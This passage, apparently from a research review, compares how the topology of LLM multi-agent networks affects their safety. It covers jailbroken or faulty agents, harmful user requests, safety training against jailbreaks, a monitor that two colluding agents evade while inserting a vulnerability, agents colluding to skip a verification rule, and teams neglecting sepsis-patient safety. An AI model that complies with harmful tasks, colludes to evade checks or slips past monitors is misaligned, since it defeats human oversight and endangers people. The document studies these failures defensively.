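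One of their comparisons comes close to a rewiring experiment. Connecting the two ends of the chain turns it into a cycle and makes agent 6 a direct neighbor of the attacker. Agent 6's accuracy was about 10 points lower in the cycle than in the chain.

The gap between topologies also widened as the discussion went on. After one round, all five were within 2.5 points of each other on the true-or-false statements, which would have given a designer little reason to prefer any of them. After ten rounds, the spread was 17.4 points.

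The results differed for biased and harmful content. When the attacker defended stereotypes, the healthy agents still recognized at least 99.8% of the biased statements after ten rounds in every topology. For harmful requests, the researchers switched to GPT-3.5 and put one healthy agent in a complete graph with five jailbroken ones. On a scale where higher means more harmful, the healthy agent's messages scored 0.097 and the attackers' averaged 0.920. Yu and colleagues attribute this to each model's existing safety training, which teaches it to reject bias and harmful requests but can't give it facts it doesn't know.

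### An agent that makes mistakes

An agent can also cause damage by making mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six existing multi-agent systems. In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors directly into its messages. They classified the systems as linear (messages go one way), flat (agents talk back and forth), or hierarchical (a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk to each other).

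Adding errors lowered the average task score by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of adding errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one.

That explanation is about redundancy as much as topology. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters working on the same question, with a judge above them. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer, so no other agent produced a correct version to compare with its work. A chain of three programmers who each solve the whole problem might do much better, but the study didn't test one.

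The tasks also differed between the groups. Errors lowered performance by an average of 22.6 points on code generation but only 4.7 on translation. One linear system and one flat system only generated code, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This may have made hierarchies look more robust than they are. It probably doesn't explain the gap between linear and flat systems, because each of those groups included a code-only system.

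### A user who asks for something harmful

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the attacker is the user, and the agents fail if they carry out the request. Hagag and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents the 100 harmful browser tasks described earlier, which come from the BrowserART test set, along with 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen and 44 harmful desktop tasks from OS-Harm. They arranged four specialist agents in a chain, in a mesh, or around a hub in a star.

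On the browser tasks, the star was the most dangerous, completing 31% of the harmful tasks, compared with 16% for the chain, 7% for the mesh and 10% for a single agent. On malicious code, the chain completed 42.5%, the mesh 20.6%, the star 17.5% and the single agent 9.4%. The chain was also worst on the desktop tasks, at 15.9%, compared with 13.6% for the mesh and 9.1% for the star. But there were only 44 desktop tasks, so the chain completed seven, the mesh six and the star four.

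The mesh's low rate of harm on browser tasks (7%) probably comes from refusals rather than incompetence. The mesh also completed fewer harmless tasks than the star (81% against 97.6%), but when the researchers let mesh agents see each other's full history, the mesh completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and still only 8% of the harmful ones.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that presents a general testing framework, reran the browser tasks with newer models. Qwen3-235B completed 17% of them as a single agent, 22% in a mesh and 36% in a star. The star was again less safe than the mesh, although their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. These runs didn't include a chain. The paper's desktop figures come from *Architecture Matters*, so they don't count as a second result.

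### Biased advice and invented facts

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied how a biased opinion affects other agents' decisions. Groups of five agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to the hospital within 30 days. The researchers replaced one or more agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added an openly sexist justification. After that, the agents answered normally, and the researchers counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

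The chain and the cycle were generally the most affected. With Qwen3-8B, which tended to adopt the bias, replacing agent 1's answer in the chain changed about 25% of agent 2's decisions, and replacing agent 2's answer changed 32% of agent 3's. In the complete graph, and in a mesh where each agent had three neighbors, few decisions changed until the researchers replaced four of the five agents' answers. Even then, an average of only 12% of decisions changed in the complete graph and 10% in the mesh.

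In the star network, the effect of replacing an agent's answer depended on which agent it was. Replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the hub's final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the hub's final decisions.

In Jamshidi's study of collective hallucination, the ring did best. Six agents running three different models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, while an attack planted false claims. The share of unsupported and incorrect claims was 9.1% in a ring, 12.6% in a complete graph and 13.9% in a scale-free network, which has a few highly connected hubs. These rates come from checking the agents' claims, unlike the paper's reproduction numbers. Still, the differences are small, and the paper doesn't say which agents were attacked in each topology.

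### The rankings side by side

Topologies can be ranked only within a row of the table below, because the rows use different measures and "star", "chain" and "mesh" don't always mean the same graph.

| Study | Source of harm | Measure | Safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One agent argues for false statements | Accuracy of healthy agents (higher is better) | Chain 84.2%, complete graph 80.4%, cycle 78.2%, tree 75.0%, star 66.8% |
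| Yu and colleagues | One agent argues for wrong math answers | Accuracy of healthy agents (higher is better) | Complete graph 85.8%, star 84.8%, cycle 83.9%, chain 83.7%, tree 83.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes mistakes | Points lost in average task score | Hierarchical 5.5, flat 10.5, linear 23.7 |
| Hagag and colleagues, *Architecture Matters* | User requests harmful browser tasks | Tasks completed by GPT-4o | Mesh 7%, chain 16%, star 31% |
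| Hagag and colleagues, *Architecture Matters* | User requests malicious code | Tasks completed by GPT-4o | Star 17.5%, mesh 20.6%, chain 42.5% |
| Hagag and colleagues, *Architecture Matters* | User requests harmful desktop tasks | Tasks completed by GPT-4o | Star 9.1%, mesh 13.6%, chain 15.9% |
| Hagag and colleagues, *ORBIT* | User requests harmful browser tasks | Tasks completed by Qwen3-235B | Mesh 22%, star 36% |
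| Chataigner and colleagues | Biased answers replace real ones | Decisions that change | Mesh and complete graph, then chain and cycle; the star's place depends on whether the hub is hit |
| Jamshidi | Attack plants false claims | Share of false claims | Ring 9.1%, complete graph 12.6%, scale-free 13.9% |

### What would have happened without any messages?

Most of these studies compare one network with another, or with a single agent. Neither comparison shows whether the messages between agents helped. A group can look robust simply because its healthy members outnumber the others.

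Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. One is compromised and always wrong, and each of the other four has an independent 80% chance of being right. The vote is right if at least three of those four are right, which happens 82% of the time. So the group is more accurate than a single healthy agent even if the agents don't read each other's messages. If a complete graph of the same agents also scored 82%, its connections would not have improved its accuracy.

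*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline to study misinformation without an attacker. Three copies of a model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) debated questions on commonsense, general knowledge and morality. Before the debate, one, two or all three copies read a passage containing a false claim, with no warning that it might be wrong. For comparison, the researchers showed the passage to the same number of copies, had all three answer independently, and took the majority answer.

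With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent answers. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models when the agents voted at the end. Agents that answered independently outvoted the misinformed one, but in a debate that agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misinformed agents, debate did better than the independent answers in most cases, by up to 24 points when the agents voted.

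Misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often than other agents did, so they had more chances to change a peer's mind. But when a peer disagreed with a misinformed agent, the peer adopted that agent's answer no more often than any other dissenter's.

Becker and colleagues' argument also applies to studies that compare topologies, although theirs didn't. Each topology needs a baseline with the same agents, the same exposure to false content and the same voting rule, but no messages. Yu and colleagues' data include something close to this baseline, because the healthy agents answered alone before the first round. On the true-or-false statements, reading messages made the healthy agents less accurate in all five topologies. On math, messages in the complete graph helped for two rounds, first raising accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, but had lowered it to 85.8% by round ten.

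### Testing the explanations

*Architecture Matters* provides the best evidence that the type of harm affects which topology is safest, because it kept the model, the attacker and the general design the same. When the task changed from browsing to writing code, the star topology moved from last place to first. However, the specialists' tools and roles also changed with the task, so the type of harm wasn't the only difference.

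The type of harm can also explain why two studies of bias disagree. Yu and colleagues asked agents only whether a statement was biased. Chataigner and colleagues asked agents for a prediction about a person and gave them a biased opinion as another agent's advice. In some of the Qwen3-8B justifications they read, agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions. For women, these agents now called evidence such as education insufficient, although they had accepted it before. An agent can therefore recognize bias when tested and still act on biased advice.

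The position of the compromised agent probably explains much of the disagreement about stars. Yu and colleagues' star, which ranked last, had the attacker at the hub. In Chataigner and colleagues' star, a biased answer changed 22% of final decisions if it came from the hub and almost none if it came from one outer agent. If each of the five agents is equally likely to be the biased one, the average is about 4%. But an attacker who can choose a position will choose the hub, so a star can look safe on average even though its worst case is unsafe.

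In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, biased answers generally did more damage when they came later. With Gemma-4-26B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions on average, while replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. A late answer has fewer healthy agents between it and the final decision, which is a reason to test several positions in each topology.

The two studies that reached opposite verdicts on the chain also set it up differently and measured different things. In Yu and colleagues' study, agents discussed in both directions and could revise their answers ten times, and the result was averaged over all the healthy agents, including those far from the attacker. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, each agent answered once, after reading only the previous agent's answer, and the last agent decided for the group.

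Aggregation rules also differed within Chataigner and colleagues' study. The complete graph and the mesh used a majority vote, while the other three topologies let one agent decide. When the researchers replaced four agents' answers in the mesh after the first round, 10% of Qwen3-8B's individual decisions changed but only 5% of the group's did, so the vote halved the measured effect. But voting can't be the only reason dense networks did well, because their agents also changed fewer individual decisions before the vote.

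Those agents also had the advantage of making an independent decision before reading anyone else's, while most agents in the chain read a neighbor's answer first. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give every topology the same vote and the same independent first round.

The studies may disagree partly because their attacks lasted for different lengths of time. Yu and colleagues' attacker kept arguing for ten rounds, while Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's answer only once, after which the agent could recover. In their dense networks, the affected agents' decisions moved back toward normal in the next round. This difference may be why the complete graph looks so robust in Chataigner and colleagues' study, while accuracy in Yu and colleagues' complete graph fell by almost 14 points. It could also help explain why the cycle did badly in Chataigner and colleagues'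 study and the ring did well in Jamshidi's, since Jamshidi's agents had five rounds to correct each other.

When the attacker is the user, safety depends on whether some agent recognizes the request as harmful and refuses. In *Architecture Matters*, Hagag and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4o agents refused while planning or after starting work. They also counted runs in which the agents did something harmful but didn't finish the task.

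| Task and topology | Refused while planning | Refused later | Harmful action, task unfinished | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Browser, star | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% |
| Browser, chain | 53% | 6% | 25% | 16% |
| Browser, mesh | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Code, single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| Code, star | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
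| Code, chain | 8.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 42.5% |
| Code, mesh | 33.1% | 26.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

On the browser tasks, agents rarely refused after planning, so when a topology weakened refusals at the planning stage, few later refusals made up for it. The researchers' explanation is that each mesh agent saw the whole goal, while specialists in the star saw only small instructions, such as to click or open a page. An instruction to write malicious code is easier to recognize as harmful on its own, which would explain why the star's coding specialists often refused requests the hub had accepted.

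The agents in the coding chain handled design, coding, review and testing, in that order. The researchers suggest that this made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. Only 8.1% of runs ended in a refusal at the planning stage. If they are right, the cause was what each agent could see rather than how the agents were connected, so a chain that passed the user's original request to every agent might behave more like the mesh.

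The ranking can also depend on what counts as a failure, as the last two columns show. On code, the star completed fewer harmful tasks than the mesh, but its agents took at least one harmful action in slightly more runs (42.5% versus 40.0%). On the desktop tasks, the single agent completed the fewest harmful tasks but took a harmful action as often as the chain, in 22.7% of runs.

On the browser tasks, the safest topology varied by model. The star was also worst for Qwen3-VL, with 37% of harmful tasks completed, against 21% for the chain and 20% for the mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh (36%) and the star (35%) were about equally bad, and the chain was better (26%). Claude Sonnet 4 had the reverse of Qwen3-VL's order, with 1% in the star, 3% in the chain and 5% in the mesh, but those figures represent one, three and five tasks, so the reversal may be chance.

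Differences between topologies mostly disappeared with GPT-5.4, which completed at most 3% of the browser tasks and 1.2% of the coding tasks in any topology. But it completed 11.4% of the desktop tasks in the chain and 6.8% in both the star and the mesh. Together, the three models given the desktop tasks succeeded in 19 of 132 attempts in the chain, 14 in the mesh and 9 in the star. All three models attempted the same 44 tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 132 separate tasks would be.

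Models can also respond to the same message in opposite ways. In the chain and the cycle, Qwen3-8B moved toward the injected bias, while Gemma-4-26B moved away from it. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of the chain's final decisions without favoring either direction. An audit of only the gap between men and women would have missed most of those changes.

**Network size.** Size can't explain most of the disagreements, because nearly all of these networks had between two and six agents. Yu and colleagues also tested larger ones. With one attacker in their star, accuracy on the true-or-false statements was 66.8% with five healthy agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine. If the outer agents still formed a ring, each one read the attacker and two healthy neighbors at every network size, which may be why adding healthy agents didn't steadily raise accuracy.

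Size could matter much more in larger systems, but we can't tell from any of these rankings whether a chain or a complete graph of 100 agents would be safer.

### Why training on the hardest graph isn't enough

No topology was the most dangerous in all of these results, so a developer with a limited budget can't use them to pick one topology, train agents there, and expect them to be safe in the others. GPT-4o's worst result was in the star in browser tests but in the chain on code. In Yu and colleagues' study, however, false statements did the least damage in the chain.

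Preventing these failures also seems to require different skills. A specialist in a star has to notice that a small, ordinary-looking instruction may serve a harmful goal. An agent late in a chain has to question a specification that several others have already accepted. An agent in a complete graph has to resist a persistent attacker while still accepting good corrections. Training agents in one of these skills might not teach them the others, but these studies can't show whether it does because none of them involved training agents.

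Training could also change the ranking. The large differences between topologies appeared in models that often complied with harmful requests. In models that usually refused, the differences shrank or the order changed. If safety training makes a compliant model usually refuse, the hardest topology may change, so a developer would need to measure all the topologies again after training.

Even with the topology fixed, protection against one threat may not work against another. Hagag and colleagues tested this in *ORBIT* on a star network of GPT-5.4 agents that fixed software bugs. A monitor that checked each action cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. Two agents working together to insert a vulnerability succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor, probably because each agent's actions looked harmless on their own. The monitor didn't change the agents'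 weights, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

These results support testing hardened agents in at least a chain, a complete graph and a star, with separate star tests for a compromised agent at the hub and at an outer position. Each topology would need to be tested with more than one kind of harm, because the same graph can rank safest or least safe depending on the harm.

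## Do agents hardened on one network stay safe on another?

No published study appears to have trained agents on one topology, tested them on another, and compared them with agents trained on that second topology. Two studies by Pan and colleagues come closest. *Evo-MARL* trained agents on a chain and tested them on the chain and one other structure. *AdvEvo-MARL* tested trained agents on three topologies but didn't state which topology they were trained on. Attack success fell in every structure in both studies, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much of the gain carried over.

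### Training on a chain

The agents in *Evo-MARL* use small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. They train on the analyst–solver–verifier chain described earlier. The final response gets a reward of +1 for being safe and +0.5 for being correct, and negative rewards for being unsafe or incorrect.

The attacks come from a pool that changes during training. The researchers keep the attacks that worked and create new ones from them by changing a prompt at random (mutation) or combining parts of two prompts (crossover). This helps the attacks keep up as the agents improve. The researchers don't update the attackers' weights, so the attackers themselves don't learn.

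To update the agents' shared weights, the researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with other responses to the same task. The model produces a group of responses, and response i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the penalties mirror the bonuses, so that a safe but incorrect response earns 0.5 and an unsafe, incorrect one earns −1.5. If four responses earn 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last one less likely. The third response was safe, but it has almost no effect because its reward equals the group's mean.

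For each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, GRPO tries to increase this quantity:

min[ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i] − βD_KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip limits ρ to between 1−ε and 1+ε, so changing a probability by more than that in one update doesn't raise the objective. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that distance.

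One weakness of this reward is that it depends only on the final response, so the analyst can repeat the attack and still earn the full reward if the verifier removes it. That does little harm in the training chain, but it could be dangerous in a network where no other agent checks the analyst's message.

### From the chain to a hierarchy

In Pan and colleagues' second test structure, a multimodal agent, which accepts images as well as text and is easy to jailbreak, answers first. Three other agents then decide in turn whether to agree with its answer. Pan and colleagues call this structure hierarchical, although it isn't a tree. The trained Qwen2.5 models accept only text, so they presumably served as the three judges.

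The researchers tested the two structures on different benchmarks. They gave the text-only system, which matches the training chain, 315 English prompts from MultiJail. They gave the hierarchy 280 prompts from JailBreakV and 110 from the multimodal part of HarmBench.

| Structure | Benchmark | Model | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, trained | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
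| Chain | MultiJail | 1.5B | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Chain | MultiJail | 3B | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| Hierarchy | JailBreakV | 1.5B | 22.6% | 17.4% | 23% |
| Hierarchy | JailBreakV | 3B | 51.7% | 46.5% | 10% |
| Hierarchy | HarmBench | 1.5B | 69% | 48% | 30% |
| Hierarchy | HarmBench | 3B | 76% | 68% | 11% |

The relative reductions on the hierarchy were about as large as the one on the chain for the 1.5B model, and somewhat smaller for the 3B model. But most of these reductions could be due to chance. If every prompt counted as an independent run, only the drop from 69% to 48% would exceed two standard errors. The real samples were probably smaller, because on the hierarchy the researchers counted only prompts that had already broken the first agent.

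Whenever training elsewhere helps, carryover is at least as large as the relative reduction. The denominator of carryover is the gain from training on the test topology itself, which can't be larger than the untrained failure rate because failures can't fall below zero.

For the 1.5B model on HarmBench, carryover is at least 0.30. It would be exactly 0.30 if training on the hierarchy had stopped every attack, and 1 if that training had left attack success at 48%, as training on the original network did. Nobody trained agents on the hierarchy, so we don't know whether the true value is in that range or above it. For the 3B model, the lower bound is only about 0.1.

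The hierarchy is also a fairly easy test of transfer. Its judges act in sequence, so it resembles a longer chain more than a star or a complete graph, and judging another agent's answer is close to what the verifier did in training. But switching to attacks with images may have made the test harder, so the chain and hierarchy results can't isolate the effect of the structure.

A judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the hierarchy. Pan and colleagues checked that the trained agents remained useful, and accuracy on 100 math problems rose from 43% to 48% for the 1.5B model and from 57% to 60% for the 3B model. But they tested this in the text-only system, so the results don't rule out judges that reject too much.

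### Training the attackers too

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, the attackers learn as well. The researchers used known jailbreak techniques to rewrite 1,000 harmful requests as attacks, then fine-tuned the attackers on about 4,000 examples that showed step by step how to write such attacks. After this warm-up, attackers and defenders trained against each other. The attackers earned rewards when the system's final output was harmful, while the defenders tried to solve math problems and stay safe.

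The defenders' reward depends on their own responses as well as on the final output, so an agent can no longer earn full marks just because a teammate cleaned up after it. The reward is

R = αs + βt + γf

where s is 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, t is 1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, and f is a small reward for using the required format. In the first half of training, safety has twice the weight of correctness (α = 1, β = 0.5). In the second half, the weights are reversed.

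Pan and colleagues also compute advantages by comparing teammates within one run, whereas GRPO compares several runs of the same task. Each agent's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its team (attackers or defenders). If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, the mean is 0.5 and their advantages are 1, 1 and −2.

A reward that every defender receives equally has no effect on these advantages, because subtracting the mean removes it. If the researchers added the same final-output reward to each defender's own reward, the defenders would learn only from differences between their own responses. They don't explain how they combined the two rewards, so it's unclear how much the final output shaped what the agents learned.

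### Results on three topologies

The tests used three agents connected in a chain, a tree or a complete graph. In the tree, two agents exchanged messages and a third summarized the exchange as the final output. The table shows the 7B model's results on 60 questions from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, after an attacker inserted harmful content into the user's instructions.

| Topology | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, trained |
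|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 25.6% | 1.7% | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| Tree | 35.0% | 0% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Complete graph | 28.3% | 6.7% | 48.8% | 36.1% |

Training sharply reduced attack success on all three topologies, but contagion on the complete graph stayed high. On the chain, the rates after training correspond to one unsafe agent in one of the 60 runs. On the complete graph, the final output was harmful in only 4 runs, but on average about 1.1 of the three agents behaved unsafely at some point during a run.

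The other tests show the same pattern. Averaged over all seven combinations of attack and task, training the 7B model cut attack success by 89% and contagion by 80% on the chain, 90% and 71% on the tree, and 80% and 46% on the complete graph. The gap between the two reductions was wider for the 3B model on the hijacked AIME questions in the complete graph, where attack success fell from 26.7% to 4% but contagion fell only from 53.3% to 47.2%.

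These figures come from Pan and colleagues' results table, which contradicts their text in places. They write that their models' contagion stayed below 35%, but the table has values as high as 50.4%. They also call 65.5% an attack success rate for one of the other defenses, but it is a contagion rate.

The table's two contagion rates may have different denominators. With 60 questions and three agents, there are 180 chances for an agent to be unsafe, and the trained rate of 36.1% is 65 out of 180. But no whole number out of 180 gives the untrained rate, which is 48.75% before rounding. That rate would fit 117 out of 240, so the researchers may have counted more agents or messages in the untrained runs. The reduction in contagion is therefore less certain than the reduction in attack success.

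### Safe answers from unsafe agents

The gap between attack success and contagion suggests that the trained agents in the complete graph often recovered from an attack instead of resisting it. Some produced unsafe content, but the group corrected or discarded it before the final output. In a chain, if the first agent refuses, it may protect the agents after it, because they read only its message. In a complete graph, an unsafe message from any agent reaches both others.

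An agent that relies on its peers to correct it can look safe in a complete graph and fail after an operator moves it to the end of a chain, where no other agent reads its answer before the user does. The chain result is somewhat reassuring because the trained agents there were rarely unsafe in the first place. But if the researchers trained separate agents for each topology, the agents that did well on the chain aren't the ones that relied on correction in the complete graph.

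Agents with tools can do damage before anyone corrects them, so a 36.1% contagion rate is probably a better measure of their risk than a 6.7% attack success rate.

Results from the malicious-personality attack, which changes one agent's instructions, may overstate how well agents resist each other's messages. With the trained 7B model in a complete graph, attack success fell from 33.7% to 0%, and contagion fell from 43.1% to 2.6%. Contagion would have been at least 33.3% if one agent in three had misbehaved in every run, so the attacked agent itself seems to have rarely misbehaved, which would have left the others few harmful messages to resist.

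So unless the count excluded the malicious agent, that agent must have behaved safely in nearly every run. The training may have taught the model to refuse the malicious role, which is useful if an attacker can only change an agent's instructions. An attacker who replaces the agent with a different, unsafe model would bypass that protection, and the other agents would have to resist its messages.

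### Which topology did the agents train on?

Whether these results show carryover depends on the training topology. The first version of the paper doesn't specify it, and neither does the abstract of the version that Pan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. There are at least three possibilities:

- **They trained on one topology.** The results would then be one row of a transfer matrix, and the lower bound would apply. If the agents trained only on the chain, average carryover for the 7B model's attack success would be at least 0.90 to the tree and 0.80 to the complete graph. For contagion on the complete graph, the bound would be 0.46.
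- **They trained on all three.** This would be topology-varied training, but without a held-out topology to show whether it works on unfamiliar graphs.
- **They trained separate agents for each topology.** The results would then tell us nothing about carryover, because each set of agents took its test on the topology it had trained on.

The researchers don't say which topology they trained the agents on, so their results show that trained agents can be safe on several topologies, but not that safety training carries over from one to another.

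One comparison in the same study suggests that we shouldn't assume safety carries over. Pan and colleagues tested a training-free defense in which each agent checked whether its input was harmful before responding. When user instructions were hijacked, the check lowered attack success for the 7B model on the chain for all three types of task. On the complete graph, it raised attack success for two of the three, including from 28.3% to 38.3% on AIME. A defense can therefore help in one topology and possibly do harm in another, although the AIME increase is a difference of only six runs.

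### Two networks trained separately

In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) nearly filled in a small transfer matrix. They gave the same kind of safety training to two systems, each with four Qwen3-8B agents. One was a chain in which a solver, a verifier, a corrector and a decider worked in order. The other was a hierarchy in which three analyzers worked independently and sent their answers to a synthesizer.

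In each system, the researchers replaced one agent with a version of the model that no longer refused harmful requests. They replaced the solver in the chain and the synthesizer in the hierarchy, because the substitute did the most damage in those positions. They then trained the agents to prefer messages from successful runs over messages from failed ones. Each role updated its own copy of the weights, and the method repeatedly moved the copies back toward each other. Ordinary centralized training gave similar results.

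The table shows attack success on 159 HarmBench prompts. The two empty cells are the ones needed to measure carryover.

| Trained on | Tested on chain | Tested on hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.8% | 52.8% |
| Chain | 25.2% | – |
| Hierarchy | – | 26.4% |

These gains, 17.6 points for the chain and 26.4 points for the hierarchy, are the denominators in the carryover formula. The hierarchy's gain is about five standard errors, large enough for a meaningful ratio, while the chain's is about 3.4. The training changed small sets of added weights, called adapters, on the same base model, so the researchers could probably fill in the empty cells by swapping the adapters and rerunning the tests, without new training. Chen and colleagues call for tests on more varied topologies in their limitations.

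But even a complete matrix wouldn't show what the agents had learned. The researchers also trained the unsafe agent, because a real defender might not know which agent was compromised. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching that agent to refuse again rather than teaching the others to resist it. To separate these effects, someone would have to test the trained system with a new unsafe agent.

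What the agents learned also seems to depend on what happened in the training runs, as the same method produced large or small gains depending on the structure and the attack. Without a compromised agent, training lowered attack success on the StrongReject benchmark from 81.8% to 50.2% in the chain, but only from 86.6% to 78.9% in the hierarchy. With a compromised synthesizer, attack success in the hierarchy fell from 88.2% to 44.1%.

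Even the length of a chain may matter. In a three-agent chain with a compromised solver, the training lowered attack success on HarmBench by only 3.1 points, compared with 17.6 points in the four-agent chain. Chen and colleagues caution against inferring a trend from this one extra result.

### New limits and new partners

The most direct transfer test on trained agents changed their messages and partners instead of the graph. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work over ten episodes. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete log. Logs were typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent could send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so following the rule meant rejecting the work every time.

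The agents' work was correct in about 87% of episodes, and feedback after each verdict showed whether the verdict was correct. An agent that followed the rule therefore usually got feedback that its verdict was wrong. Before training, the agents gradually stopped following the rule, and both accepted each other's work without the log in 65% of episodes. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although no one told the agents to cooperate in breaking the rule.

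The researchers trained the agents with a reward that depended on the evidence. With the complete log, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Without it, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, even if the work was correct. After fewer than 200 training interactions of six episodes each, collusion over ten episodes fell to 1%. When the logs could be sent, the share of verdicts that accepted work with the log in hand rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents hadn't simply learned to reject everything.

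The same trained weights also kept collusion at or near zero when the researchers reworded the rule, halved the message limit or doubled it. Untrained agents colluded in at least 40% of episodes in these settings. By the lower bound, carryover to each setting was close to 1. The message limit is part of how a network works because it determines how much each connection can carry. But the test had only two agents, so it can't show what happens when an agent gains neighbors or moves to a different position.

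Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent still refused to accept work without evidence, but its partner's behavior didn't change. In a larger network, an agent trained this way might keep its own decisions safe while the agents around it continued to accept work without evidence.

Their analysis of rewards suggests why some training might transfer better than other training. Suppose an agent without the log earns +1 for accepting correct work and −(1+λ) for accepting incorrect work, where λ is an extra penalty. For rejecting, it earns −1 if the work was correct and +1 if it wasn't. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting has the higher average reward when

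λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

With λ = 5, a reward based on outcomes favors rejecting unverified work from a peer that is right 75% of the time, because λ is above the threshold of 4. If the peer is right 87% of the time, the threshold rises to about 11.4, and the same reward favors accepting. Rewiring can change how reliable an agent's peers are, so this reward could teach a habit that suits only the training network. Luo and colleagues' evidence-based reward favors rejecting unverified work however often the peer is right. It could therefore carry over better to a new topology, but nobody has tested that.

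### From one agent to a team

The models in these training studies are far weaker than the best current ones. The nearest evidence for stronger models comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether safety training on single agents holds up in a team. The study compared each of five Anthropic models working alone with a team made up of that same model. Each team was a star network, with a project manager at the hub and eight coders around it.

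In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap, at about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so good transfer on one task doesn't guarantee good transfer on another.

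Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves problems to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they noticed harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them or treat them as another agent's responsibility.

The researchers also added a group chat that all nine agents could read and post to, turning the star into something close to a complete graph. This helped Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 somewhat, but it didn't reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent. The extra connections gave the coders a way to raise safety problems but didn't make any of them responsible for doing so.

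This experiment shows that safe behavior in a single agent can weaken in a network even when every agent is cooperative. It doesn't measure carryover between topologies, because none of the agents were compromised and moving from one agent to nine changed the division of labor as well as the graph. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that resistance to attacks can also fall short in a network when defenders are trained individually. When one agent had a malicious personality, they found a 12% gain in robustness from training the defenders together instead.

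The most reliable fix that Srinivasan and colleagues found was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the project manager write a shared safety document. On the sepsis task, these changes to the agents' instructions returned the teams' safety to the single-agent range without changing the models' weights. A team that fails after rewiring may therefore need clearer responsibilities rather than more training.

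## Does joint training fit agents to the network they were trained in?

When agents train together, each one learns from messages the others wrote, and the network determines which messages it receives. Agents could therefore learn habits that work only in the training network. They could also learn more general habits, such as checking any message before acting on it. No study has tested these two possibilities against each other for safety training, so most of the evidence is indirect.

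### How the graph enters an agent's training

Take a chain of three agents that receives a question q. Chen and colleagues write the agents' messages as

m₁ = g₁(q; θ₁)

m₂ = g₂(q, m₁; θ₂)

m₃ = g₃(q, m₂; θ₃)

where θᵢ is agent i's trainable weights and gᵢ is the process that turns its input into a message. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

m₃ = g₃(q, g₂(q, g₁(q; θ₁); θ₂); θ₃)

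Agent 1's training objective therefore depends only on θ₁, agent 2's depends on θ₁ and θ₂, and agent 3's depends on θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Agent 3's training can change only θ₃, but the messages it trains on change whenever agent 1 or agent 2 changes.

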